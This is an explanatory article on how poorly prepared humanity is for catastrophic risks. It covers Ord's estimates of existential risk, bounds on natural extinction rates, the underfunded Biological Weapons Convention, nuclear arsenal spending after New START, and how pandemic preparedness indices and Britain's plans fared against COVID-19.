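# Why humanity is poorly prepared for the risks it creates, and how little AI spending goes to safety

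## What it means to be poorly prepared

Preparedness for catastrophe is the money, people, plans, knowledge and legal powers that a society has to prevent a disaster or limit its harm. Many researchers think it lags far behind the dangers people now create, above all nuclear war, engineered disease and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They consider AI the clearest case, because companies spend far more on making it capable than on making it safe. In the best-known version of the general complaint, the philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity spends more each year on ice cream than on preventing the catastrophes that could end its future.

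Ord puts spending on existential risk at less than a thousandth of a percent of world product, which in 2018 meant less than about $860 million. Ice cream sales that year were more than 60 times as high. IMARC Group's *Ice cream market* (2019), the market report behind the comparison, put them at $57.7 billion worldwide, or about 0.07 percent of world product.

The smaller figure, below $1 billion, depends on a narrow but defensible way of counting. Governments have spent billions of dollars on biodefence alone, and far more on cutting carbon emissions, so the total must include money aimed specifically at existential catastrophe and leave out most spending that might reduce the risk as a side effect. Including ordinary public health or arms control would give a very different number. Ord proposed raising the total at least a hundredfold, which would put it above spending on ice cream, and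 suggested 1 percent of world product as a longer-term target.

### Kinds of risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, Ord has in mind an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a lasting worldwide tyranny. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people across much of the world, though *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the research, notes that this wider term has no single precise definition. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population, which makes it a global catastrophe by almost any definition, but the survivors rebuilt and humanity's survival was never in doubt.

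People often confuse extinction with existential catastrophe. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), an Australian minister described extinction as the loss of the whole species, then gave Ord's figure of 1 in 6 as the odds of it. That figure is for existential catastrophe, which also includes futures where people survive in ruins or under permanent oppression, so the odds of extinction alone must be lower.

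Risks can also be natural, meaning they exist without human activity, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, or anthropogenic, meaning they arise from human activity. Some are a mix of the two. Ord gave pandemics as an example in Clearer Thinking's interview *How can we save the world?* (2021), because a virus may start in an animal but aircraft carry it across the world in a day.

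### What survival proves

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, and no natural event has ended the species in that time. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord gives a simple argument that this record implies a low natural risk of extinction. If the risk were 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be 0.99^2000, or about 1 in 500 million. Unless humanity has been extraordinarily lucky, the natural risk must be far below 1 percent per century.

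*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the natural extinction rate could be, given that humanity has survived for 200,000 years. It assumes a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity would have had about a 10 percent chance of surviving 200,000 years; at 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. The natural rate is therefore probably below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, or roughly 1 in 870 and 1 in 140 per century. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, some two million years ago, lowers the probable upper bound to about 1 in 8,700 per century. The actual natural risk may be well below these bounds.

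Nobody could look back on a history in which humanity had died out, so our long record of survival might reflect luck that every observer must share. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer this objection by imagining a much more dangerous world, in which species like ours usually vanish within a thousand years. Any lineage that produced scientists there would probably have done so quickly, so those scientists would be surprised to find a past as long as 200,000 years. In the simplest model, where the capacity for science arrives by a single chance step, correcting for the bias raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two. The argument fails only if that capacity takes close to 200,000 years to develop and hardly ever less, which they find implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia, which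 suggests that the timing can vary widely.

These ceilings hold only for dangers that have stayed level or declined over the whole period, so they are little help in estimating the risk from new technologies such as nuclear weapons, which date from 1945. The same calculation on 81 years of survival, with the same 10 percent standard, excludes only risks above about 1 in 35 a year. Humanity could have faced a 1 percent chance of extinction in each of those years and still had a better than 40 percent chance of reaching 2026. The record is even shorter for engineered viruses and advanced AI. The ceilings for natural risks may also be slightly misleading, because they ignore how an old hazard might interact with the fragile systems on which modern civilisation depends, as the risk researcher Seth Baum cautions in work that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite.

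The evidence on human-made risks is fragmentary. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if only one such war in a thousand ended in extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes. This calculation rests on Kennedy's guess and an assumed chance of extinction.

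### How large the human-made risks may be

Ord nevertheless gives numbers, because he thinks a phrase like "grave risk" could mean anything from 1 to 99 percent. He puts the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse at about 1 in 100 for the whole twentieth century, and existential risk at about 1 in 6 for the next hundred years. The breakdown below comes from *The case for reducing existential risks*, an article by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity of which Ord was a trustee.

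| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with human interests | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes, including some not listed here | 1 in 6 |

These are one person's judgements, and their bases differ greatly. The natural figure is based on the survival record and the typical lifespan of a species, about a million years. The AI figure is the product of two opinions, as Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues: a 50 percent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20 percent chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Someone who now thinks such a system is nearly certain, but keeps the 20 percent,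 would put the risk from AI alone at about 1 in 5. Ord asks readers to rely on the table only for the right order of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it is reasonable to see some guesswork even in that, and they cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that the estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high.

Other estimates vary widely. The philosopher William MacAskill, a close collaborator of Ord's, puts the risk of extinction this century at around 1 percent. Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed specialists at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk and got an estimate of 19 percent for extinction before 2100. That this is close to Ord's 1 in 6 is only weak support for either figure. People who attend such a conference mostly chose the subject because they already thought the danger was serious, and 80,000 Hours concedes that this selection probably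 raises researchers' estimates.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt at better forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers recruited 170 people, about half of them subject experts and half "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Participants forecast the answers to 59 questions alone, debated them within their own group and then in mixed groups, and forecast again, with incentives for care at each stage. The two groups' forecasts did not converge. The median expert ended with about a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with about 1 percent. No one can yet tell whether the superforecasters' skill at short-term prediction or the experts' greater knowledge of the technologies is more useful for forecasting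 as far ahead as 2100.

A more recent survey, published by Grace and colleagues in 2024, covered AI alone and drew responses from 2,778 AI researchers. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to advanced AI causing human extinction or something equally bad. Selection bias probably works differently here, since the respondents make their living from AI. But being able to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects, and answers that move by 13 points with the wording do not reflect settled beliefs.

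Even the lowest of these figures, 1 percent, is a hundred times Ord's estimate for all natural risks combined. Human-made risk is therefore greater than natural risk whichever figure is right, though its size is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

### When a budget is too small

Spending is the most convenient measure of preparedness because budgets can be added up and compared across countries. But the totals depend heavily on how spending is labeled, and much research makes AI both safer and more capable. Staff counts help where skilled people are scarcer than money. For AI, another measure is how much compute, or computing power, safety teams have, because without it they cannot experiment on the systems that matter. Plans show whether anyone has decided in advance who does what, although a plan is worth little if officials ignore it in an emergency. Legal powers, such as the authority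 to inspect a laboratory or halt a dangerous product, may cost almost nothing and still matter more than a large budget.

None of these measures shows by itself that preparation is inadequate. Judging that requires a standard. The usual one in economics is that spending on a risk is too low when one more unit of effort would reduce expected harm by more than it costs. Expected harm is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by its size. If *p*(*s*) is the probability that remains after spending *s* dollars, and *H* is the harm in dollars, spending is too low whenever −*p*′(*s*) × *H* is greater than 1. Economists have built fuller models of the best amount to spend, but this condition is at their core. The cost should include whatever else society gives up, such as the benefits of a medicine that safety rules delay.

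Two invented risks show why the size of a budget settles so little.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Harm if it happens | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Expected harm per year | $1 million | $100 billion |
| Present yearly budget | $200,000 | $20 billion |
| Proposed extra spending | $100,000 | $100 million |
| Share of the risk it would remove | 1/20 | 1/100 |
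| Expected harm it would prevent | $50,000 | $1 billion |

The budget for Risk A would barely pay for a small office, but it is adequate because another $100,000 would prevent only $50,000 of expected harm. The budget for Risk B is 100,000 times larger but still inadequate, because each additional dollar would prevent ten dollars of harm.

Whether spending on Risk B is adequate depends most on the least certain figure, the share of the risk that extra money would remove. If the best remaining projects were poor and $100 million would remove only one part in 2,000 of the risk, it would prevent only $50 million of harm, and $20 billion would already be enough. Disagreement about the probability can matter less. A sceptic who thought Risk B six times less likely, which is roughly the gap between the tournament's superforecasters and its experts, would still expect the original proposal to prevent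 about $170 million of harm for its $100 million. The ice-cream comparison therefore omits the most important information, which is how much harm additional spending would prevent.

Whether spending on prevention looks worthwhile also depends on whose harm a government counts. Protection from a global catastrophe is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so each party is tempted to leave the cost to others. A country that stops an engineered virus at its source protects people in countries that contributed nothing, and it cannot charge them. People not yet born also benefit, but they can neither vote nor pay. Suppose one country would receive 5 percent of the benefit from the extra $100 million on Risk B. Its share of the prevented harm would be $50 million, half of what it would have to spend, so a government that counted only its own citizens would decline,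 even though the world would get back ten times the cost.

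## Money and staff for preventing biological and nuclear war

Treaties against biological and nuclear weapons are public goods, and they receive little funding. Much of the money that prevents such wars passes through other budgets, so treaty funding understates the total. Defenders of nuclear weapons also regard the weapons themselves as a means of prevention.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins as weapons, to destroy any they hold, and not to help anyone else make them. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling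 of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, puts the membership at 189 states. Israel has never signed, and Egypt and Syria signed without ratifying.

A state that suspects another of violating the Biological Weapons Convention can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. No international inspectors visit laboratories. The Soviet Union, which had helped draft the treaty, ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after joining it, and Russia admitted this only in 1992.

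In 1995 member states of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would have made them declare their most relevant laboratories and factories and open them to visits by an international body. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks stopped. American officials argued that inspectors would miss a determined cheater but would learn drug companies' trade secrets and the details of defensive research. The first objection is hard to dismiss, because a vaccine plant can use much of the same equipment to make a weapon, and a weapons team can scrub a room clean and later regrow its stock from a vial. Supporters of the protocol replied that inspections could deter cheating without catching every violation, since each visit would force a cheating government to hide more and trust more people with the secret.

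Unlike the BWC, the treaty on chemical weapons has an enforcement body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs about 500 people and spends around €80 million a year. Chemical weapons are easier to police than biological ones because a militarily useful stock weighs tonnes and its ingredients come from a limited number of factories. The same number of inspectors would therefore provide less assurance about biological weapons, though presumably still some.

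Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) exchange yearly reports instead of undergoing inspections. The reports cover their laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual disease outbreaks. No international body checks these reports, and the most members to submit one in any year is 113, about three-fifths of the total.

### A small office and a restaurant

The treaty's only permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit, an office in Geneva that the members created in 2006. It organises meetings, collects the yearly reports, encourages the remaining countries to join and keeps a database of requests for help and offers of it. It has no power to investigate anyone. In 2022 the members increased its posts from three to four. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five of the unit's officers and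 an intern, so donors may be paying for someone beyond the regular posts. Each five-yearly review conference must renew the unit, and it receives nothing from the UN's own funds, as its chief told delegates at a meeting covered by the BioWeapons Prevention Project.

Ord said that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. He compared the treaty's budget of $1.4 million, from a 2019 BWC document, with the $2.8 million a year it cost to run an average restaurant, according to McDonald's annual report for 2018. On those figures, the treaty's budget was half the restaurant's running cost.

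The comparison with a restaurant may no longer hold. If the budget had grown by a third, in line with the unit's staff, it would now be about $1.9 million, still well below the restaurant's cost. But the treaty's costs also depend on its meetings, and since 2023 a new working group has had 15 days of meetings a year. The BWC Meeting of States Parties (2010) received an estimate of $2,010,300 for servicing two meetings in 2011. A year with many meetings could therefore raise the treaty's total cost above the 2018 cost of a restaurant without adding anyone to watch for violations.

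The budget also omits most of what governments spend on the same problem. Canada alone has committed C$4.5 million over about three years, under *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) in Africa*, to help countries in Africa, South-East Asia and the Pacific join the treaty and write it into national law. That is roughly C$1.5 million a year, close to the treaty's whole 2019 budget. The Council of the European Union also funds BWC work through the UN's disarmament office. The United States spends well over $1 billion a year on biodefence (vaccines, drugs and detectors intended mainly for a deliberate attack), more than 700 times the figure Ord used.

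Biodefence does a different job from the treaty, however. It limits the damage from an attack, and may discourage one by making it less useful, but it does little to reveal a secret weapons programme. It can also add to suspicion, since defensive research on dangerous germs may look like weapons work to other countries. Russia has pressed for the yearly reports to cover military laboratories that countries run overseas. If biodefence is counted, the world spends more on preventing biological attack than on one restaurant, but it still spends nothing on international inspectors to look for breaches of the treaty.

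### Talks on strengthening the treaty

Members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's last scheduled session opens in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and lasts five days. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, formally or informally, according to Richard Guthrie's *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026).

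The percentage makes the talks sound closer to success than they are. The group works by consensus, so any country can block the report, and if one does, no country has to honour the paragraphs it has already accepted. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Iran and Russia as the two states that had raised objections in recent sessions. Other countries had disputes too. The United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification and resisted letting donors other than member states pay into a new fund. In August the chair set aside the hardest subjects, including the role of consensus in any new bodies, so that work on the rest could continue.

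Even if the draft were adopted in full, it would not produce inspections soon. It would create one body to advise on science and another to promote peaceful cooperation in biology. Guthrie's *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) describes a plan for a further working group on compliance and verification, which would meet for 20 days a year. Guthrie hoped that substantive negotiations might follow the 2032 review conference, 31 years after the first attempt collapsed.

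Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that many governments would then pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates have begun to wonder whether to work instead through the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

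More money could pay for a larger support unit, but that unit could not overrule a government that withholds its consent. Russian objections over the role of observers have prevented the treaty's annual meetings from properly discussing its budget since 2022, according to CBW Events. The December 2025 meeting was due to last three days but closed on the first, after adopting its report without agreeing on a programme of work or rules of procedure. Three weeks earlier, the members of the OPCW (2025) had adopted a programme and budget for the next two years.

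Money is nonetheless a separate constraint. Guthrie estimated that the first phase of reform would cost two to three times the treaty's current budget, or $2.8 million to $4.2 million based on the 2019 figure. That is a small sum, but CBW Events reported that many governments allow no growth in their payments to international bodies, and that delegates were already struggling to get larger contributions approved at home.

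The BWC may have helped despite its small budget. Guthrie points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. It is hard to know how much it deserves, since germs are also awkward weapons that can infect the attacker's own side, and a successful secret programme would leave no public trace. The technology is also changing. The working group's chair opened the August session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature.

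The reforms would not have to achieve much to justify their cost. If they cost an extra $3 million a year and an engineered pandemic would do $10 trillion of harm, they would pay for themselves by lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 3 in 10 million. Nobody has measured whether a panel of science advisers and another round of talks would achieve even that, so it is a matter of judgement.

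### Spending on nuclear arsenals

By contrast, governments spend heavily on nuclear weapons, which are themselves the source of the danger. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) estimates in *Premeditated* (2026) that nine countries spent $118.8 billion on their arsenals in 2025, or about $3,768 a second.

| Country | Spending on nuclear weapons, 2025 | Share of its military spending |
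|---|---|---|
| United States | $69.2 billion | 7% |
| China | $13.5 billion | 4% |
| United Kingdom | $12.6 billion | 14% |
| Russia | $9.5 billion | 5% |
| France | $7.7 billion | 11% |
| India | $2.8 billion | 3% |
| Pakistan | $1.5 billion | 10% |
| Israel | $1.2 billion | 3% |
| North Korea | $0.7 billion | 6% |

These figures vary in quality. China publishes no reliable number, so ICAN assumes that nuclear weapons take 4 percent of Chinese military spending, based on estimates from 2011 and 2020. China has expanded its arsenal since then, and if the true share were 6 percent, its nuclear spending would be about $20 billion. ICAN also reports that worldwide spending rose by $16.8 billion, or 19 percent, from 2024, but a rise of $16.8 billion to a total of $118.8 billion would be about 16 percent. Spending grew rapidly by either percentage. The United States accounted for more than half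 of the total, so errors about the smaller arsenals hardly affect it.

Spending on nuclear weapons will probably keep rising. According to ICAN, the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses budgets for the US Congress, projects that American nuclear forces will cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons, and many of the new systems should stay in service past 2050.

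### Private and public money for reducing the risk

Private foundations pay for much of the independent work on avoiding nuclear war, including policy research, training for new specialists and unofficial meetings between experts from rival countries. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, was for years the largest of these donors. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field, with its final grants planned to run until about 2023. Private grants for nuclear security totaled very roughly $50 million a year before the exit, including about $15 million from MacArthur, and closer to $30 million afterwards. These totals are much less certain than the American arsenal figures because they depend on which grants count as nuclear work and when a grant spread over several years is counted.

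Even with that uncertainty, the nine countries spend thousands of times as much on their nuclear arsenals as foundations spend on reducing the risk from them. The ratio is about 2,400 to 1 if foundations spend $50 million a year, and about 4,000 to 1 if they spend $30 million.

Foundation grants of this kind have occasionally mattered a great deal. As the Soviet Union fell apart in 1991, researchers with foundation support helped persuade American senators to pay for securing and dismantling its weapons. The programme that followed deactivated more than 7,000 nuclear warheads. But this is the field's standard example, and it is weak evidence of what an ordinary grant achieves. The dismantling also needed government money on a scale no foundation could have provided.

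Governments supply most of the money for prevention, so private grants are a poor measure of total spending. The US Department of Energy has been spending more than $2 billion a year on nuclear nonproliferation, which includes securing bomb material and detecting smugglers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that checks whether countries divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, spends roughly €150 million a year on those inspections. With these two items added to the private grants, the ratio is a little over 50 to one instead of thousands to one, and including other governments' programmes would lower it further.

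Much of this public money, however, goes to keeping weapons from terrorists and from countries that do not yet have them. A war between the United States and Russia, or the United States and China, could kill far more people, and preventing one depends more on diplomacy. The direct cost of a negotiating team is small even by the standards of private philanthropy, so its budget is a very poor measure of whether governments are trying hard enough.

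Nuclear arsenal budgets also include some spending on safety. The United States is projected to spend more than $100 billion over a decade on nuclear command, communications and early-warning systems. Better sensors can prevent a false alarm from starting a war, and secure communications help a president to stop one. But the same equipment also lets a president launch missiles before an enemy's warheads arrive, which leaves only minutes to discover a mistake. Its cost therefore can't be divided neatly between making war less likely and making it easier to fight.

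### What remains after New START

Limits on weapons can reduce danger at little cost, but the most important set, the New START treaty, expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010. Each agreed to deploy no more than 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads, meaning those on long-range missiles and bombers, and no more than 700 of the missiles and bombers themselves, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. The treaty also let each side carry out inspections on the other's territory, but these stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. By the time the limits expired, the two sides had already lost most of their means of checking them.

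The United States and Russia now have no formal limit on their strategic arsenals. *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian daily Kommersant, describes this as the first time since the 1970s that the two countries have had no nuclear arms treaty, no unwritten understanding and no talks on a new agreement. Some older agreements survive, including one from 1971 on preventing accidental nuclear war, but they reduce the danger of miscalculation without capping the number of weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons. A newer treaty bans them outright, and by ICAN's count 99 countries have signed or joined it, but none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has.

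*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal under which neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months, a period that ended in August. Russia also proposed keeping the limits on warheads for another year if the United States did the same. Washington did not take up the offer because it did not want to restrain its forces while China was enlarging its arsenal.

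The United States wants any new nuclear arms agreement to include China, but China says the United States and Russia should make deep cuts first. China has more than 600 warheads, while the other two have over 5,000 each, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. Both positions are understandable, because a cap agreed only with Russia could leave the United States facing two large rivals, while a freeze on all three arsenals would hold China's at about an eighth the size of either of the others.

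The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication channel, either of which would cost far less than a new missile.

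### Weapons as a form of prevention

Supporters of nuclear deterrence would reject the comparison between arsenals and grants. In their view, the $118.8 billion is itself spending on prevention, because governments are afraid to attack when devastating retaliation is certain. The great powers fought two world wars between 1914 and 1945 but have not fought a full-scale war against one another in the 81 years since. Deterrence may well have contributed to this, along with trade, alliances and the memory of the earlier wars.

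ICAN argues instead that governments cite a dangerous world to justify their arsenals without admitting how much those arsenals add to the danger. The long peace since 1945 cannot settle the argument, because 81 years without catastrophe rules out only a high yearly risk.

Nuclear weapons probably make a great-power war less likely and certainly make it more destructive, and the disagreement is about how to weigh these two effects. No one knows the real numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that without nuclear weapons such a war had a 2 percent chance of starting each year and would kill 50 million people, for an expected toll of 1 million deaths a year. If nuclear weapons cut the chance to 0.2 percent but the war would kill 1 billion people, the expected toll would be 2 million a year. Deterrence would prevent nine wars in ten but double the expected deaths. If the chance fell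 to 0.05 percent instead, the expected toll would be 500,000 a year, half of what it would be without the weapons. A person who cares especially about human survival would give extra weight to the larger war, because civilisation recovered from the world wars but might not recover from this one.

Someone who supports nuclear deterrence can still doubt that the latest spending increase was worth the money. Deterrence requires enough weapons that some would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate, and France has relied for years on fewer than 300. American planners reply that they need a larger force because they must deter both Russia and China and protect allies. Even a sceptic could accept that some new spending may make war less likely, because a government whose submarines are sure to survive a first strike has less reason to fire its missiles on an unconfirmed warning. Extra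 warheads are harder to justify this way, especially if the other side builds more in response.

None of this justifies cutting the small budgets for prevention. Deterrence can fail because of a false alarm or a misread military exercise, so people who rely on it have as much reason to support crisis communication as people who want to abolish nuclear weapons. Replacing the roughly $15 million a year that the MacArthur Foundation used to give would cost as much as the nine nuclear-armed countries spend on their arsenals in 66 minutes.

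## Pandemic plans before and after COVID-19

COVID-19 makes it possible to check pandemic plans against a real pandemic, which nobody can do with plans for nuclear war. Before the virus appeared at the end of 2019, governments had warnings, written plans and a published ranking of their readiness. Gulf News' *World leaders renew commitment to pandemic preparedness* (2026) reports that the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) links the pandemic to losses of over $10 trillion and more than 20 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) between 2020 and 2023. Those deaths equal about 0.25 percent of the world's population, compared with 1 to 5 percent for the influenza of 1918.

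### Warnings in 2019

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent group convened by WHO and the World Bank, published its first report in September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases. It warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The board had imagined the influenza of 1918 spreading through today's larger population, which travels much faster.

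The board also checked whether governments had followed the advice of panels that met after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. Governments had carried out many of the recommendations badly or not at all, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report highlights threat of a respiratory pathogen* (2019). The board described a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest once it fades.

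The first Global Health Security Index, published a month later, scored 195 countries out of 100. Researchers answered 140 questions about each country from public data, according to Maizland's *What a Global Health Survey Found Months Before the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020). The questions covered prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms and general vulnerability. The average score was 40.2, and the 60 high-income countries averaged only 51.9, according to the GHS Index's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019). The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

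Both publications were right that the world was unready, though almost any large pandemic would have confirmed that forecast. The ranking of countries was a bolder claim, and researchers could soon compare it with deaths from COVID-19.

### How well the scores predicted deaths

If the index measured something useful, countries with higher scores should have had lower death rates. Most early tests did not find this. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that neither the index nor the Joint External Evaluation, a separate assessment that countries carry out with WHO, correlated with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died. Several other studies found that countries with higher scores had done worse, according to the literature review in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed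 countries fared worse*.

Factors other than preparation can explain why better-prepared countries recorded more COVID-19 deaths. The virus reached rich, well-connected countries early, before doctors knew how to treat it. Those countries also have older populations, and they test more, so they record deaths that a poorer country would miss.

In Europe, the result changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with deaths per person in the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52, so higher-scoring countries tended to have more deaths per person. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, the direction the index's designers would have expected. The correlation with the share of known cases that ended in death was stronger, at −0.74.

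This finding only partly restores the index's credibility. A correlation of −0.55 means the scores account for about 30 percent of the variation in death rates (0.55 squared), and only among a small group of fairly similar countries. By July 2021 vaccines had also reached much of Europe, so part of the pattern may reflect which governments bought and delivered them fastest. Wealth, or trust in government, could also raise a country's score and lower its deaths even if the preparations themselves had little effect.

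Comparing states within one country removes some of these differences. In *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, Boyce (2023) compared two indices of US states' preparedness from 2019 with deaths in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., over three periods between March and December 2020. In the first period, states with higher ratings on either index had higher reported death rates. In the second, higher ratings on one index were associated with fewer excess deaths. Most of the comparisons showed no association.

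The United States had the best preparedness score in the world, yet more than a million people there died of COVID-19. The indices mainly measured capacity, such as laboratories, hospital beds and laws. They could not measure whether a president would follow scientific advice or whether people would obey the laws.

Countries seem to have learned more from recent, painful outbreaks than from assessments of their preparedness. MERS, a coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015. The government then changed the law to allow emergency approval of diagnostic tests and faster tracing of patients' contacts, and it used both powers within weeks of its first COVID-19 case. South Korea's death rate stayed far below that of the United States or Britain throughout 2020. Other things besides the new laws helped, including widespread mask wearing.

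### What a risk register leaves out

Many governments use a national risk register, a ranked list of possible emergencies, to decide what to prepare for. Officials usually write one scenario for each danger, estimate how likely it is over the next few years and how much harm it would do, and place it in one square of a grid. Dangers that rate high on both get the most attention.

This works reasonably well for floods and power cuts, which happen often enough for officials to count. It works less well for rare disasters, partly because the grid uses broad bands and the top band has no upper limit. Britain's 2023 register put every event that would kill more than 1,000 people in the same band, whether it would kill 2,000 or 20 million.

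The invented example below scores each danger from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplies the two scores, which is a common way to turn the grid into a ranking.

| | Severe flood | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 30% | 0.1% |
| Likelihood points | 5 | 1 |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 | 10 million |
| Impact points | 3 | 5 |
| Score | 15 | 5 |
| Expected deaths per year | 30 | 10,000 |

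The flood scores three times as high, although the pandemic has more than 300 times as many expected deaths.

Short planning horizons add to the problem. A disaster with a 1 percent chance each year has about a 5 percent chance of happening within five years, so preparing for it is easy to put off, even though it has a 63 percent chance of happening within a century. Officials also have no past frequency from which to estimate the likelihood of an unprecedented event, so they may leave it off the grid or replace it with a milder version that has already happened.

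Leaving some dangers out of a risk register can be defended, because its main readers are emergency planners, hospital managers and fire chiefs, who need to know what they are likely to face soon and can do nothing about an asteroid. The omissions become a problem when a government has no other process for those dangers.

### Britain's plan for influenza

The 2017 edition of Britain's risk register ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest dangers to the country, with as many as 750,000 deaths in a reasonable worst case. In a separate entry for new infectious diseases, officials expected up to 100 deaths. They apparently based that figure on SARS and MERS, two coronavirus diseases that had caused very few cases in Britain. Doctors have since recorded COVID-19 on more than 230,000 British death certificates.

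Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs Britain's official pandemic inquiry, published its first report in July 2024. In a statement for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), she concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Ministers and officials had discussed influenza for years, but their preparations were inadequate for Covid-19. She also found fatal flaws in how the government assessed risks, and a complex system of institutions with overlapping responsibility for emergencies.

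The inquiry judged the government's 2011 pandemic strategy out of date, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents English health service trusts. Planners had assumed that a new influenza would spread whatever the government did, so they prepared to treat the sick and manage the dead but gave little thought to stopping transmission. When COVID-19 arrived, Britain had no system ready for large-scale testing and tracing, and no worked-out policy on lockdowns. Officials had rehearsed for a MERS outbreak in 2016, in an exercise called Alice that raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but they did little with the lessons.

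Planners had good reason to put influenza first, since it had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, but they were wrong to prepare for so little else. A larger budget for the same plan would not have helped much. Britain had already spent about £424 million on Tamiflu, an influenza drug that does not work against coronaviruses.

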